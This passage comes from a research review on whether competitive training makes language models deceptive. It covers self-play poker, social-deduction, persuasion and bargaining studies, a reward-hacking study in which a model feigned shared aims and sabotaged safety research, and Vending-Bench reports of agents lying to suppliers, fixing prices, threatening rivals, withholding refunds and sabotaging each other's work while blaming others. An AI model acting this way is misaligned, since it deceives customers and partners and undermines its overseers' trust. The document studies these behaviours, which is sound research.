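Machiavellian selection depends on lasting relationships, like those among the chimpanzees at Arnhem, who had to live with the consequences of their betrayals. Agents in a training game often lack such relationships because they meet for a few turns and never again, or have no record of each other if they do.

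Short games therefore make step 3 less plausible as a claim about political skill, because an agent has no reason to learn how to manage a coalition that lasts for years. But short games also remove a reason to be honest. Suppose a liar gains 3 points now and loses 1 point in each later meeting with a partner who remembers the lie. The liar finishes 3 points ahead if there is only one game, but 2 points behind if they meet five more times.

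Keeping the same agents together and letting them remember one another should discourage crude lying. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect lasting relationships to produce better detection of cheats, and then better ways of evading detection. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

### Learning to lie and to doubt at once

In self-play, the same network can be both the liar and its victim. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models against themselves at noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Kuhn poker is a tiny version of poker played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts in one chip and receives one card, and the higher card wins. A player may bet a second chip, and the other must then match the bet or give up.

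A bet normally indicates a good card, so betting with the jack, the lowest card, is tactical deception in the primatologists' sense. The same network plays both players, but each player's prompt shows only that player's card. When the network bluffs as the first player, its prompt as the second player doesn't reveal the bluff.

Suppose the player in seat A has the jack, the player in seat B has the queen, and A bets. To keep the numbers simple, let the reward be the chips won or lost on this hand, although Liu and colleagues scored whole games as a win, a draw or a loss. There are two possible outcomes:

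- B gives up. A gains 1 chip and B loses 1.
- B matches the bet and wins. A loses 2 chips and B gains 2.

As in the older bargaining experiment, training compares each reward with an average, which Liu and colleagues kept separately for each seat. Suppose both averages are zero. If B gives up, training makes A's bluff with a jack more likely in future, along with the reasoning that led to it, and makes B's surrender less likely. Both changes are made to the same network's weights, so a single successful bluff changes how the network plays both seats. If B matches the bet instead, training makes the bluff less likely and matching the bet more likely.

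Distrust doesn't grow without limit, because sometimes A really has the king. Let $q$ be the share of bets that are bluffs when B holds the queen. Matching the bet wins 2 chips against a bluff and loses 2 against a king, while giving up always loses 1. Matching is therefore better when

$$2q-2(1-q)>-1, \quad\text{that is, when } q>\tfrac14$$

Bluffing has a limit too. A player who holds the jack and does not bluff will lose 1 chip. If the opponent gives up with probability $f$, bluffing is better when

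$$f-2(1-f)>-1, \quad\text{that is, when } f>\tfrac13$$

Lying is worthwhile only if opponents give up often enough, and doubting opponents is worthwhile only if they lie often enough. A network that improves at both can settle on a mixture of lying and doubting, or its behaviour can keep cycling around that mixture. This resembles the contest between deceivers and wary cooperators in McNally and Jackson's model, except that one network learns both roles.

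The results look like an arms race between equals. Throughout training, the model won only 51 or 52 per cent of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. In one sample of its reasoning at poker, the model wrote that its opponent had held the king twice and so "likely has strong cards or bluffs consistently". It then considered bluffing with a jack, for the poor reason that the opponent matched bets so aggressively.

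Liu and colleagues also tested the models on Truth and Deception, a game they had not trained on. One model's win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6 to 84.0 per cent. But a model trained only on noughts and crosses, where there is nothing to hide, reached 79.9 per cent, so most of the gain probably came from playing better in general rather than from deceit carrying over from training.

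Self-play of this kind supports step 3 because it clearly creates pressure to deceive and to detect deceit. Its effect on the danger is mixed, since a model that has learned to doubt may be harder to exploit and more useful for catching lies. Developers may prefer to train the two skills in separate models. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator of false statements and a detector in turns, holding one fixed while the other learns. The aim is to improve the detector, which developers could use without releasing the generator. The two skills are harder to separate when one network has learned both.

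### Whether copies count as kin

If two agents are copies of one network, one might expect them to treat each other as family. Haldane's example of the drowning children is one case of a general rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, that natural selection can favour helping a relative when

$$rB>C$$

where $r$ measures how closely the two are related, $B$ is the benefit to the relative and $C$ is the cost to the helper. Suppose an act costs the helper 3 and benefits the other by 4. Between full siblings the left side is only 2, so selection does not favour helping. Between identical twins $r$ is 1, the left side is 4, and it does. Copies of a network share all their numbers, so the rule seems to predict that they will help one another whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

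But self-play follows this rule only if the designers build it in. Liu and colleagues credited each seat's reward to that seat's own words. If one copy gave up 3 points so that the other could gain 4, training would discourage the gift. The 4 points would reinforce whatever the other copy had said, such as a plea for help, so the network could learn both to beg and to refuse.

If designers share rewards, as Ngo suggested, by adding a fraction $w$ of the other agent's reward to each agent's own, training encourages help when $wB>C$. The fraction $w$ takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule, but it doesn't depend on ancestry or shared weights. Designers could set $w$ to 1 for two unrelated models and to 0 for two identical copies.

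Something like kinship can return when developers choose between whole models. Suppose they run a team of copies of each candidate and keep the model whose team does best. This favours models whose copies help one another, because all the copies in a team succeed or fail together. Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AI systems favour each other over people, to whom they are less closely related. He states Hamilton's inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.

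This possibility affects step 4. Loyal copies should deceive each other less, but they might also cover for one another when people try to supervise them. Their loyalty is limited because a copy has to recognise that it is dealing with another copy, and even then the two may be bargaining for clients with conflicting interests.

### Hunger, rank and brain tissue

Male apes fight partly over mates, but a language model doesn't mate or go hungry, and high rank brings it nothing unless the designers attach a reward to it. This difference weakens step 2 of the analogy, at least for status-seeking, and reduces the danger. The strongest objection is that designers often put substitutes for food and mates into their games. Ngo's agents competed for virtual food, and any scarce resource that helps an agent win could have the same effect. A model may also have learned human ambitions from text, even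 though it lacks the bodily needs that produce them.

Language models also lack a body's energy limits. In González-Forero's models, brain tissue used so much energy that intense competition could leave individuals unable to sustain a large brain. A network normally stays the same size throughout training, so it can learn a new tactic without growing. Developers do pay for computing power, especially when a model writes long chains of reasoning, but the model doesn't have to obtain energy to survive. In this respect, an arms race could go further among networks than among apes, which increases the danger at step 3.

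Yet competition doesn't always improve a network's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues stopped keeping a separate average for each seat, training became unstable. The models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

### How much of the training is competitive

Primates live among rivals from birth, and their ancestors did so for millions of years. A language model may compete only briefly, after long pretraining. Liu and colleagues' training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples each, or 51,200 samples in all, and took about 25 hours on eight processors. Pretraining a recent model typically involves trillions of words. If motives grow with practice, as in Ngo's account, such brief competition is a good reason to expect less from both step 3 and step 4.

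A small amount of late training can still change a model a great deal. In the same experiment, one model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although this training used only games. Liu and colleagues had set to zero the penalty that developers often use to keep a model close to its starting point. These are changes in capability, and dispositions may be harder or easier to change.

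Developers can also change the amount of competitive training. They could continue it for much longer if it keeps producing more capable models, though Liu and colleagues found that the gains began to level off. They could also alternate it with training in good character, as *Selective breeding* suggests laboratories may already do with other kinds of reinforcement learning. A model might then unlearn some of its bad habits before the next contest, or it might learn to confine them to contests.

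## Experiments that train language models to compete, 2025–2026

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models to win games, customers or negotiations, and then compared the trained models with the originals. The results would support steps 3 and 4 of the argument only if the trained models deceived or sought power more than models trained similarly without rivals, and did so outside the training task as well. So far, the studies have measured skill and honesty but not power-seeking, and most have looked for dishonesty only in the training task.

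### Rivals as teachers

Competition can make a language model more capable. Liu and colleagues trained one model by self-play, and it scored 44.5 per cent on their reasoning tests. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model scored 39.7 per cent. Another copy trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent. But its reasoning improved less than the self-play model's, probably because it had mainly learned that opponent's weaknesses.

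A copy that played only Kuhn poker, the bluffing game, scored 43.4 per cent, so the other games added little. To find out what had carried over from the games, Liu and colleagues had another model look for habits of reasoning in the game records and in solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the game-playing model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the game records and 71 per cent of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the game records but only 28 per cent of the solutions. Skills learned through competition can therefore carry over, though unevenly. Liu and colleagues did not test whether dishonesty also carries over.

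Rewarding a model only for winning does not always work. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) placed one learning player among fixed language models in games where some players secretly work against the group. In one such game, *Werewolf*, the learning player's average reward rose to about 0.88, where 1 is a win, and then fell to 0.38. A single result at the end of a long conversation gives little information about which remarks helped. Rewarding a model for identifying the hidden teams worked better, raising one model's accuracy in *Avalon* from about 55 to 78 per cent.

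### Lies that earn reward

When the reward is for influencing others, a model may lie even to its allies. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers on a version of the game *Among Us*. Four crewmates do chores in a grid of rooms while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players talk and then vote on whom to expel. Crewmates received +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and also a reward for each message they sent:

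$$r=B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}}$$

Here $B$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the real imposter. If a message raises this sum from 0.9 to 1.5, the speaker earns 0.6. The crewmates also practised predicting who the imposter was.

The full method won about twice as many games as reinforcement learning without these additions. But the crewmates often invented evidence to persuade one another to expel the real imposter, and the formula does not depend on whether the evidence is true. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceit requires a conflict of interests between the deceiver and the deceived, yet these crewmates all wanted the same result. They were competing against the imposter, but the lies Sarkar and colleagues describe were a way of helping the listeners.

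The imposters received the opposite reward for their messages and learned to shift blame by accusing someone else. When the two sides trained in alternation, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience. They trained two models with about eight billion adjustable numbers each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two drafts, and 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. Training then made the winning draft more likely. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the drafts. Another AI model checked the results for harmful content, with these rates in the second version:

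| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populism in election messages | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

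Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The disinformation rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, which El and Zou report as a 188.6 per cent increase. Real people also found the trained models more persuasive, preferring the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 per cent of comparisons.

However, success with the audience does not explain all of this. In the simpler version of the training, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent (from about 9 to 15 of 1,024 pitches), yet its win rate against its untrained version rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the increase in misrepresentation may have come from the extra training. Training a copy on randomly picked drafts would help separate the two causes.

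This experiment also involved little rivalry, since the competing drafts came from the same model and no opponent adapted to it. The procedure resembles the common practice of training a model on whichever answers people prefer. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that misaligned behaviour can emerge when researchers reward persuasion alone, and that safeguards can reduce it.

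Bargaining is a better test because the other party can resist. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a buyer and a seller exchange messages and offers over cheap goods. If the seller of a bag of rice will accept no less than $1 and the buyer will pay no more than $2, an agent's reward is the share of the $1 gap it captures, or zero if there is no deal. A separate model that knew both limits rated honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for full helpfulness even against one's own interest. Five off-the-shelf models, including Claude Opus 4.7, already averaged below the midpoint of 2 when they knew something the other party did not.

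Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three ways: as a buyer facing a fixed seller, as a seller facing a fixed buyer, and as both at once in self-play. The trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap, or 45 cents for the rice, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35. The trained seller's honesty rating fell by up to 0.72. In one version, the seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer was agreeing to deals at a loss.

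In self-play, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43, depending on the training algorithm. The drop was no larger than against a fixed rival, although the comparison is rough because the agents had different information in the two cases. Self-play also did not make buyers more suspicious, which an arms race between lying and doubting should have done. When neither side knew the other's limit, the buyer's credulity rose by about 0.15, possibly because a buyer who distrusted the seller and walked away earned nothing.

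The honesty ratings should also be read with some caution. In one example from self-play, the trained model's messages stayed as bland as before while its offers became extreme, so a lower rating may partly reflect hard bargaining. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model that progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion and earned more than twice as much as larger models, but these gains don't necessarily mean it became less honest, since persuasion can be truthful.

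*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in lying. It distinguishes lies that a model tells on instruction from lies it tells when it merely has an incentive. Training that favoured the company over the customer did not significantly increase lying under incentive, while training for honesty significantly reduced it. Training on examples graded for deception made lies more successful but not clearly more frequent. The study covered only a few models and a modest number of conversations, so it could have missed a small increase.

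### From bluffing in games to misleading users

A model that bluffs at poker is following the rules, and its opponents can expect it to bluff. The game also assigns the role of deceiver, so a player who wants to win has little choice but to deceive. Winning such a game is therefore good evidence of a capability but weak evidence of a disposition to deceive. Liu and colleagues' noughts-and-crosses model succeeded at a game of deception, which shows that a win is ambiguous even as evidence of skill at deceit.

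*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing honesty outside the games. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on three games with hidden roles. In one, a version of Werewolf, two werewolves who know each other try to outlast four villagers, and each day the players vote on whom to execute. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then took one seat in each game, with fixed copies of itself as teammates and Google's larger Gemma 3 as the opposing team. The reward depended on whether its team won, with a penalty for unreadable moves.

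The researchers had the model play each starting position eight times. If it won two of the eight games, training made its responses in those two more likely and its responses in the other six less likely. The four-billion-parameter version won 33 per cent of its games before training, 57 per cent after imitation and 81 per cent after reinforcement learning. On three games it had not trained on, the figures were 39, 40 and 54 per cent.

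Reinforcement learning changed how the hidden players deceived. They accused someone they knew to be innocent in 34 per cent of their speeches, up from 22 per cent after imitation learning, but statements they knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 per cent. A suspicion is harder for other players to disprove than a false claim about an earlier vote. The same reward for winning encouraged some players on the other side to be more open. The villager who learns one player's identity each night disclosed such findings in 63 per cent of speeches, up from 35 per cent.

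The deceivers' success depended heavily on their opponent. Against Gemma, their win rate rose from 52 to 74 per cent, but against a model that had played no part in the training it stayed at 37.5 per cent. The other side improved against both opponents.

To see what happened outside the games, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a person, such as a known fault in a product. Another AI model played the person and judged the answers. The shares over 290 conversations were:

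| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on the games had no significant effect on how often the model answered truthfully, and outright lies became less common. But partial lies, which include concealment and evasion, rose from 27.2 to 45.3 per cent. This resembles the change in the games, where the model moved away from claims that others could disprove. It suggests that the model carried over a way of deceiving from the games without becoming more deceitful overall. That would still be a problem for developers, because an evasive answer is harder to detect than a false one.

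This reading is uncertain. Outright lies fell by 15.9 percentage points after imitation, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 9.3 to 22.5, so the test could easily miss a change of a few points in truthful answers. The model had also started to skip about 4 per cent of its turns, which could make it seem evasive. Most importantly, the experiment cannot show that rivalry caused the change, because it had no copy of the model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on a task without other players.

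### Deceit without rivals

The missing comparison matters because a model trained alone can also learn to deceive. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. A model trained without rivals learned to cheat on programming tasks. It also began to pretend to share its developers' aims and to sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either.

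Anthropic also found that the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, even though the model still cheated. This suggests that a bluff permitted by a game's rules may spread less to other behaviour than a lie that the model's instructions forbid. If so, training models on sales pitches, as El and Zou did, is more worrying than training them on poker, because their models learned to misrepresent products despite instructions to be truthful.

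Flawed supervision can have an even stronger effect than any shown so far for competition. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for task success drove deception rates to nearly 100 per cent in three tasks. The raters could not see everything the agent did, so it could raise its score through actions they would have penalised if they had seen them. A training method designed for this problem brought the rates close to zero while still improving real task success.

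Misaligned behaviour can also carry over to unrelated tasks without reinforcement learning. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a paper mainly about how models describe themselves, summarises an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model then gave misaligned responses on about 20 per cent of unrelated tasks, up from none. This is better evidence for carry-over than any of the competitive experiments provides, but the model was trained on bad examples rather than against rivals.

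In training, a fixed opponent is part of the task, much like a fixed rater who can be fooled. Competition could add an opponent that keeps adapting and a reward that depends on the opponent doing badly.

The evidence on the effect of adapting opponents is mixed. Self-play improved reasoning more than fixed opponents did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but it was less stable in He and colleagues' games. There, self-play had raised the win rate about as much as training against Gemma after 40 steps, but near step 90 training collapsed and the model generated endless text. In the bargaining experiment, self-play did not reduce honesty more than training with a fixed partner did. Longer training against an adapting rival may still produce subtler deceit, but these experiments give little reason to think that such a rival produces more deceit than an ordinary reward for results does.

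### Rivalry, self-interest and shared rewards

A reward for doing well is different from a reward for doing better than someone else. Suppose a seller captures a share $x$ of the $1 gap in the rice example, and the buyer captures $1-x$. Three possible rewards for the seller are

$$\text{own result: } x \qquad \text{joint result: } 1 \qquad \text{relative result: } x-(1-x)=2x-1$$

All three rewards are zero if there is no deal. A seller rewarded for its own result scores more at a higher price, but even a poor deal scores better than none. With the joint reward, the price makes no difference, so as long as the two agree, the seller gains nothing by misleading the buyer about its limit. With the relative reward, a seller offered 40 per cent of the gap would score −0.2 by accepting, so it would do better to refuse.

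Miceli-Barone and colleagues used the first of these rewards. Self-interest was enough to make their model less honest, even without any reward for harming the other party. Researchers could use the same bargaining game to test whether true rivalry would make the model even less honest.

Researchers could train copies of one model for the same number of steps, one with each of the three rewards. They would also need a copy that bargained with a fixed partner, and one trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning for equally long. If only the copy with the relative reward later misled people more, rivalry would be the likely cause. If all the copies rewarded for their own results misled people more, including the one with a fixed partner, self-interest would be enough to explain it. If the mathematics copy did too, the problem would lie in reinforcement learning more generally.

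Researchers should test honesty outside bargaining, for instance by asking each copy to report to a user on work that has partly failed. Only some tasks should give the model an incentive to lie. Researchers also need to know what the model believes, since a false answer may be a mistake. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) uses a test called MASK, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs. Instructing each copy to lie would show whether training had changed its ability to deceive as well as its tendency to do so.

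The test tasks should also range from ones that closely resemble the training tasks to ones that don't. Hua and colleagues trained a separate model in each of six kinds of negotiation and coordination, in an experiment described by He and colleagues. Training in one kind improved performance in another most when the two had a similar structure. If dispositions transfer the way skills do, a model trained to bargain might mislead customers but report honestly on its programming work. Repeating the tests after ordinary further training would show whether any effect lasts.

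Such an experiment would have to be large. If 1 per cent of answers are deceptive before training and 2 per cent afterwards, researchers need roughly 2,300 conversations per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Several of the rates that El and Zou measured are about this low.

One experiment outside language models varied the reward while keeping the other agents present. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) trained four agents in a simulated world where they gather materials, make tools and avoid monsters. The agents could help one another or compete for resources, so the setting was mixed-motive. In the basic version, each agent earned reward for its own achievements. A cooperative version gave all four a shared reward. A competitive version added 1 point for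 attacking another agent and subtracted 0.5 for being attacked.

Both changes reduced the number of achievements. The shared reward probably made it harder to tell whose actions had helped. In the competitive version, two agents that attacked each other once would each gain half a point, so fighting may have distracted them from making tools. Agents rewarded only for their own achievements still benefited from each other's presence. When one used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90 per cent of the time. The reward therefore affected how much the agents achieved even with the same companions present, but Ye and colleagues did not measure deceit.

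Language models can also learn from cooperative games. In MARSHAL, which He and colleagues cite, Yuan and colleagues trained models through self-play on both cooperative and competitive games, and the models got better at games they had not trained on. Yet a shared reward would not guarantee honesty. It removes the motive to cheat a partner for private gain, but the crewmates in *Among Us* shared a goal and still invented evidence because the lies helped their team.

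## Competing and cooperating frontier agents, 2026

The controlled experiments mostly trained small models. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, go through much longer training that their developers describe only in outline. In 2026, some of the best evidence about how these models treat rivals came from a simulated vending machine business.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built the simulation, called Vending-Bench. In the single-player version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money by haggling with suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The agents know that their rivals are AI systems, but human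 pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

The same agents deal with one another all year, so the Arena has some of the lasting relationships that most training games lack. But it is a test, and the models' weights don't change during a run, so it can show what earlier training produced but can't add to it.

### Lies, cartels and a threat

Andon Labs first raised concerns about Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour early in 2026. Anthropic lists this behaviour in the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. The agent fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and took advantage of a rival's desperate situation. It also promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then considered pretending that the money was on its way. It rejected this as dishonest and decided to pay because answering more emails would take too long, but then reconsidered because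 "every dollar matters".

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes more aggressive behaviour. An early version of the model competed in the Arena against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It made one competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed it for. Andon Labs never tested the final version, which Anthropic expected to behave at least somewhat better.

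Opus 4.7 behaved much like Opus 4.6. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested for faulty items. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer, quoted real prices and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena, although it joined price cartels.

The instructions in both tests encouraged ruthlessness. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs told agents that only their final bank balance counted and that they should "do what it takes to maximize profits". In the Arena, it told them to maximise their profits relative to their rivals' and warned that only the most profitable agents would continue operating after a year. Anthropic was unsure how much such wording mattered, but advised developers to be careful about telling Opus 4.6 to focus on one narrow measure of success. GPT-5.5's record suggests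 that the instructions alone did not make lying inevitable or even profitable.

Mythos Preview's threat is the clearest case of one agent gaining control over another. Whether the threat went beyond the assigned task, as power-seeking does, is less clear because the task was to beat the others. An agent with no lasting wish to dominate could have made the same threat just to help its business.

### The training that Anthropic removed

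Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, offers a partial explanation. Opus 4.7 had received training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8's training.

Andon Labs tested the new model and found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in the earlier ones. But its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that price-fixing continued, though less often. In one run, the agent considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened price wars against agents that charged less than the agreed price. Anderson overstates the improvement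 by writing that the cartels, threats and lies disappeared once Anthropic removed the training.

Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. It sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

One would expect this combination if the training had taught dishonesty and suspicion together, as self-play at poker teaches a network both to bluff and to suspect bluffs. It points to a difficulty for developers, who want agents that can recognise dishonesty without being dishonest themselves. Anthropic said it was working on training to improve the model's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical.

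Some of the losses may have occurred because Opus 4.8 kept losing track of its past dealings, which presumably makes an agent easier to swindle, whatever its training. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory sooner and had to condense its records more than twice as often. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

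Andon Labs also noticed a change in the reasons models gave for behaving well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". When Opus 4.8 refused, it seemed to be trying to avoid a penalty built into the simulation. An agent that is honest for this reason may stop being honest when it expects no penalty. Ngo had warned that later training might teach an agent to hide a motive without removing the motive itself, but a few lines of written reasoning are weak evidence that this happened here.

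### Misbehaviour returns

Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5 had planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, much as Mythos Preview had done, and had lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from another distributor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also describes five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both.

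In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally prone to collusion would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of all its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

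Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended more on how easily others could detect an offence than on how much harm it would do. That would fit the shift He and colleagues found from outright lies to claims that are harder to disprove. However, Fable 5 may have treated the offences differently for another reason, and Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one test.

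Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' findings that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, joined or proposed price agreements and paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It also broke 11 truces with other agents, while the GPT model broke two and the Kimi model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. According to TechFeed, one round ended with balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

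The broken truces make sense given the Arena's goal. If every seller keeps a price agreement, they all earn more but nobody gains a lead. An agent has a better chance of finishing ahead if it lets the others keep their prices high and then undercuts them. Undercutting betrays the other sellers but also gives customers a lower price, so a model that always kept such agreements would not obviously be better behaved.

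The evidence from Opus 5 also fits poorly with step 4, the claim about carry-over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit, in which other AI models tested it in simulated situations. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to get around safety or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. A model can apparently deceive its rivals and customers in a business simulation while behaving well in most other work. The reassurance is limited, because the audit might miss behaviour that appears only in long contests among agents.

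### Reading the sequence as a natural experiment

The step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 resembles a natural experiment, a comparison that researchers did not design. However, the two models differ in more than the training that Anthropic removed, because Opus 4.8 was a general upgrade. It did better than Opus 4.7 on the MASK honesty test and was much less likely to leave flaws in its code unreported. Dishonesty from the business training may have carried over to other work and then gone away with that training, or Anthropic may simply have become better at training honesty.

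Both models were instructed to maximise profit, so that instruction cannot explain why deception fell from one to the other. It may explain why there was so much deception to begin with. How Opus 4.7 would have behaved under milder instructions is unknown.

Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, which further complicates the comparison. In separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it could tell real work from an imitation 79 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. Recognising a simulation could make a model behave worse or better. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, whereas Opus 4.8 sometimes behaved better because it suspected that the simulation would punish collusion.

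It is also unclear whether the removed training was multi-agent training. "Robustness against adversarial agents" could equally mean practice against other learning models or against scripted scammers. The business training alone might have caused the damage. Anderson treats the episode as an example of competitive training, and Anthropic's wording is compatible with this but does not establish it.

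The behaviour of the later models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, doesn't settle the matter. If Anthropic trained them without anything like the removed component, misbehaviour does not require it, but if they received a revised version, their behaviour would strengthen the case against such training. Anthropic's statement remains the best evidence in the sequence, because a developer can compare versions of a model that outsiders never see. The statement makes it likely that some training for dealing with adversaries and running a business led a frontier model to lie, but neither it nor the controlled studies have so far isolated rivalry as the cause.

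### Price-fixing among similar agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes further experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, sellers who cannot trust one another should keep cutting prices until almost no profit is left.

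The agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they watched a public price list and matched one another's prices to the penny.

An example with invented figures shows why collusion can be worthwhile. Suppose each item costs the sellers $10 and 90 customers buy one each per round. If three sellers all charge $15, each sells 30 items and makes a $150 profit. A seller who charges a cent less takes all the customers and makes about $449, but if the others respond with a permanent price war, nobody makes much afterwards. Undercutting therefore earns about as much as three rounds of keeping the agreement, so a seller does better to keep it if more than three rounds remain. With eight sellers, each makes only about $56 a round, so keeping the agreement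 is more profitable only if more than eight rounds remain.

Lasting relationships can thus make it worthwhile for purely selfish agents to cooperate at their customers' expense. Another explanation, from Anthropic, is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, so ordinary competition disappears.

Similarity did not always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. These results give little sign that copies of a model treat each other as kin, and look more like many agents having the same idea at once.

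### Agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents receive tasks that cannot all succeed. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran 120 episodes with each model, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own, and the sabotage grew more aggressive as the conflict went on. Some agents disguised what they had done as the work of another. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

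- force, where one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, where all but one agent gave up;
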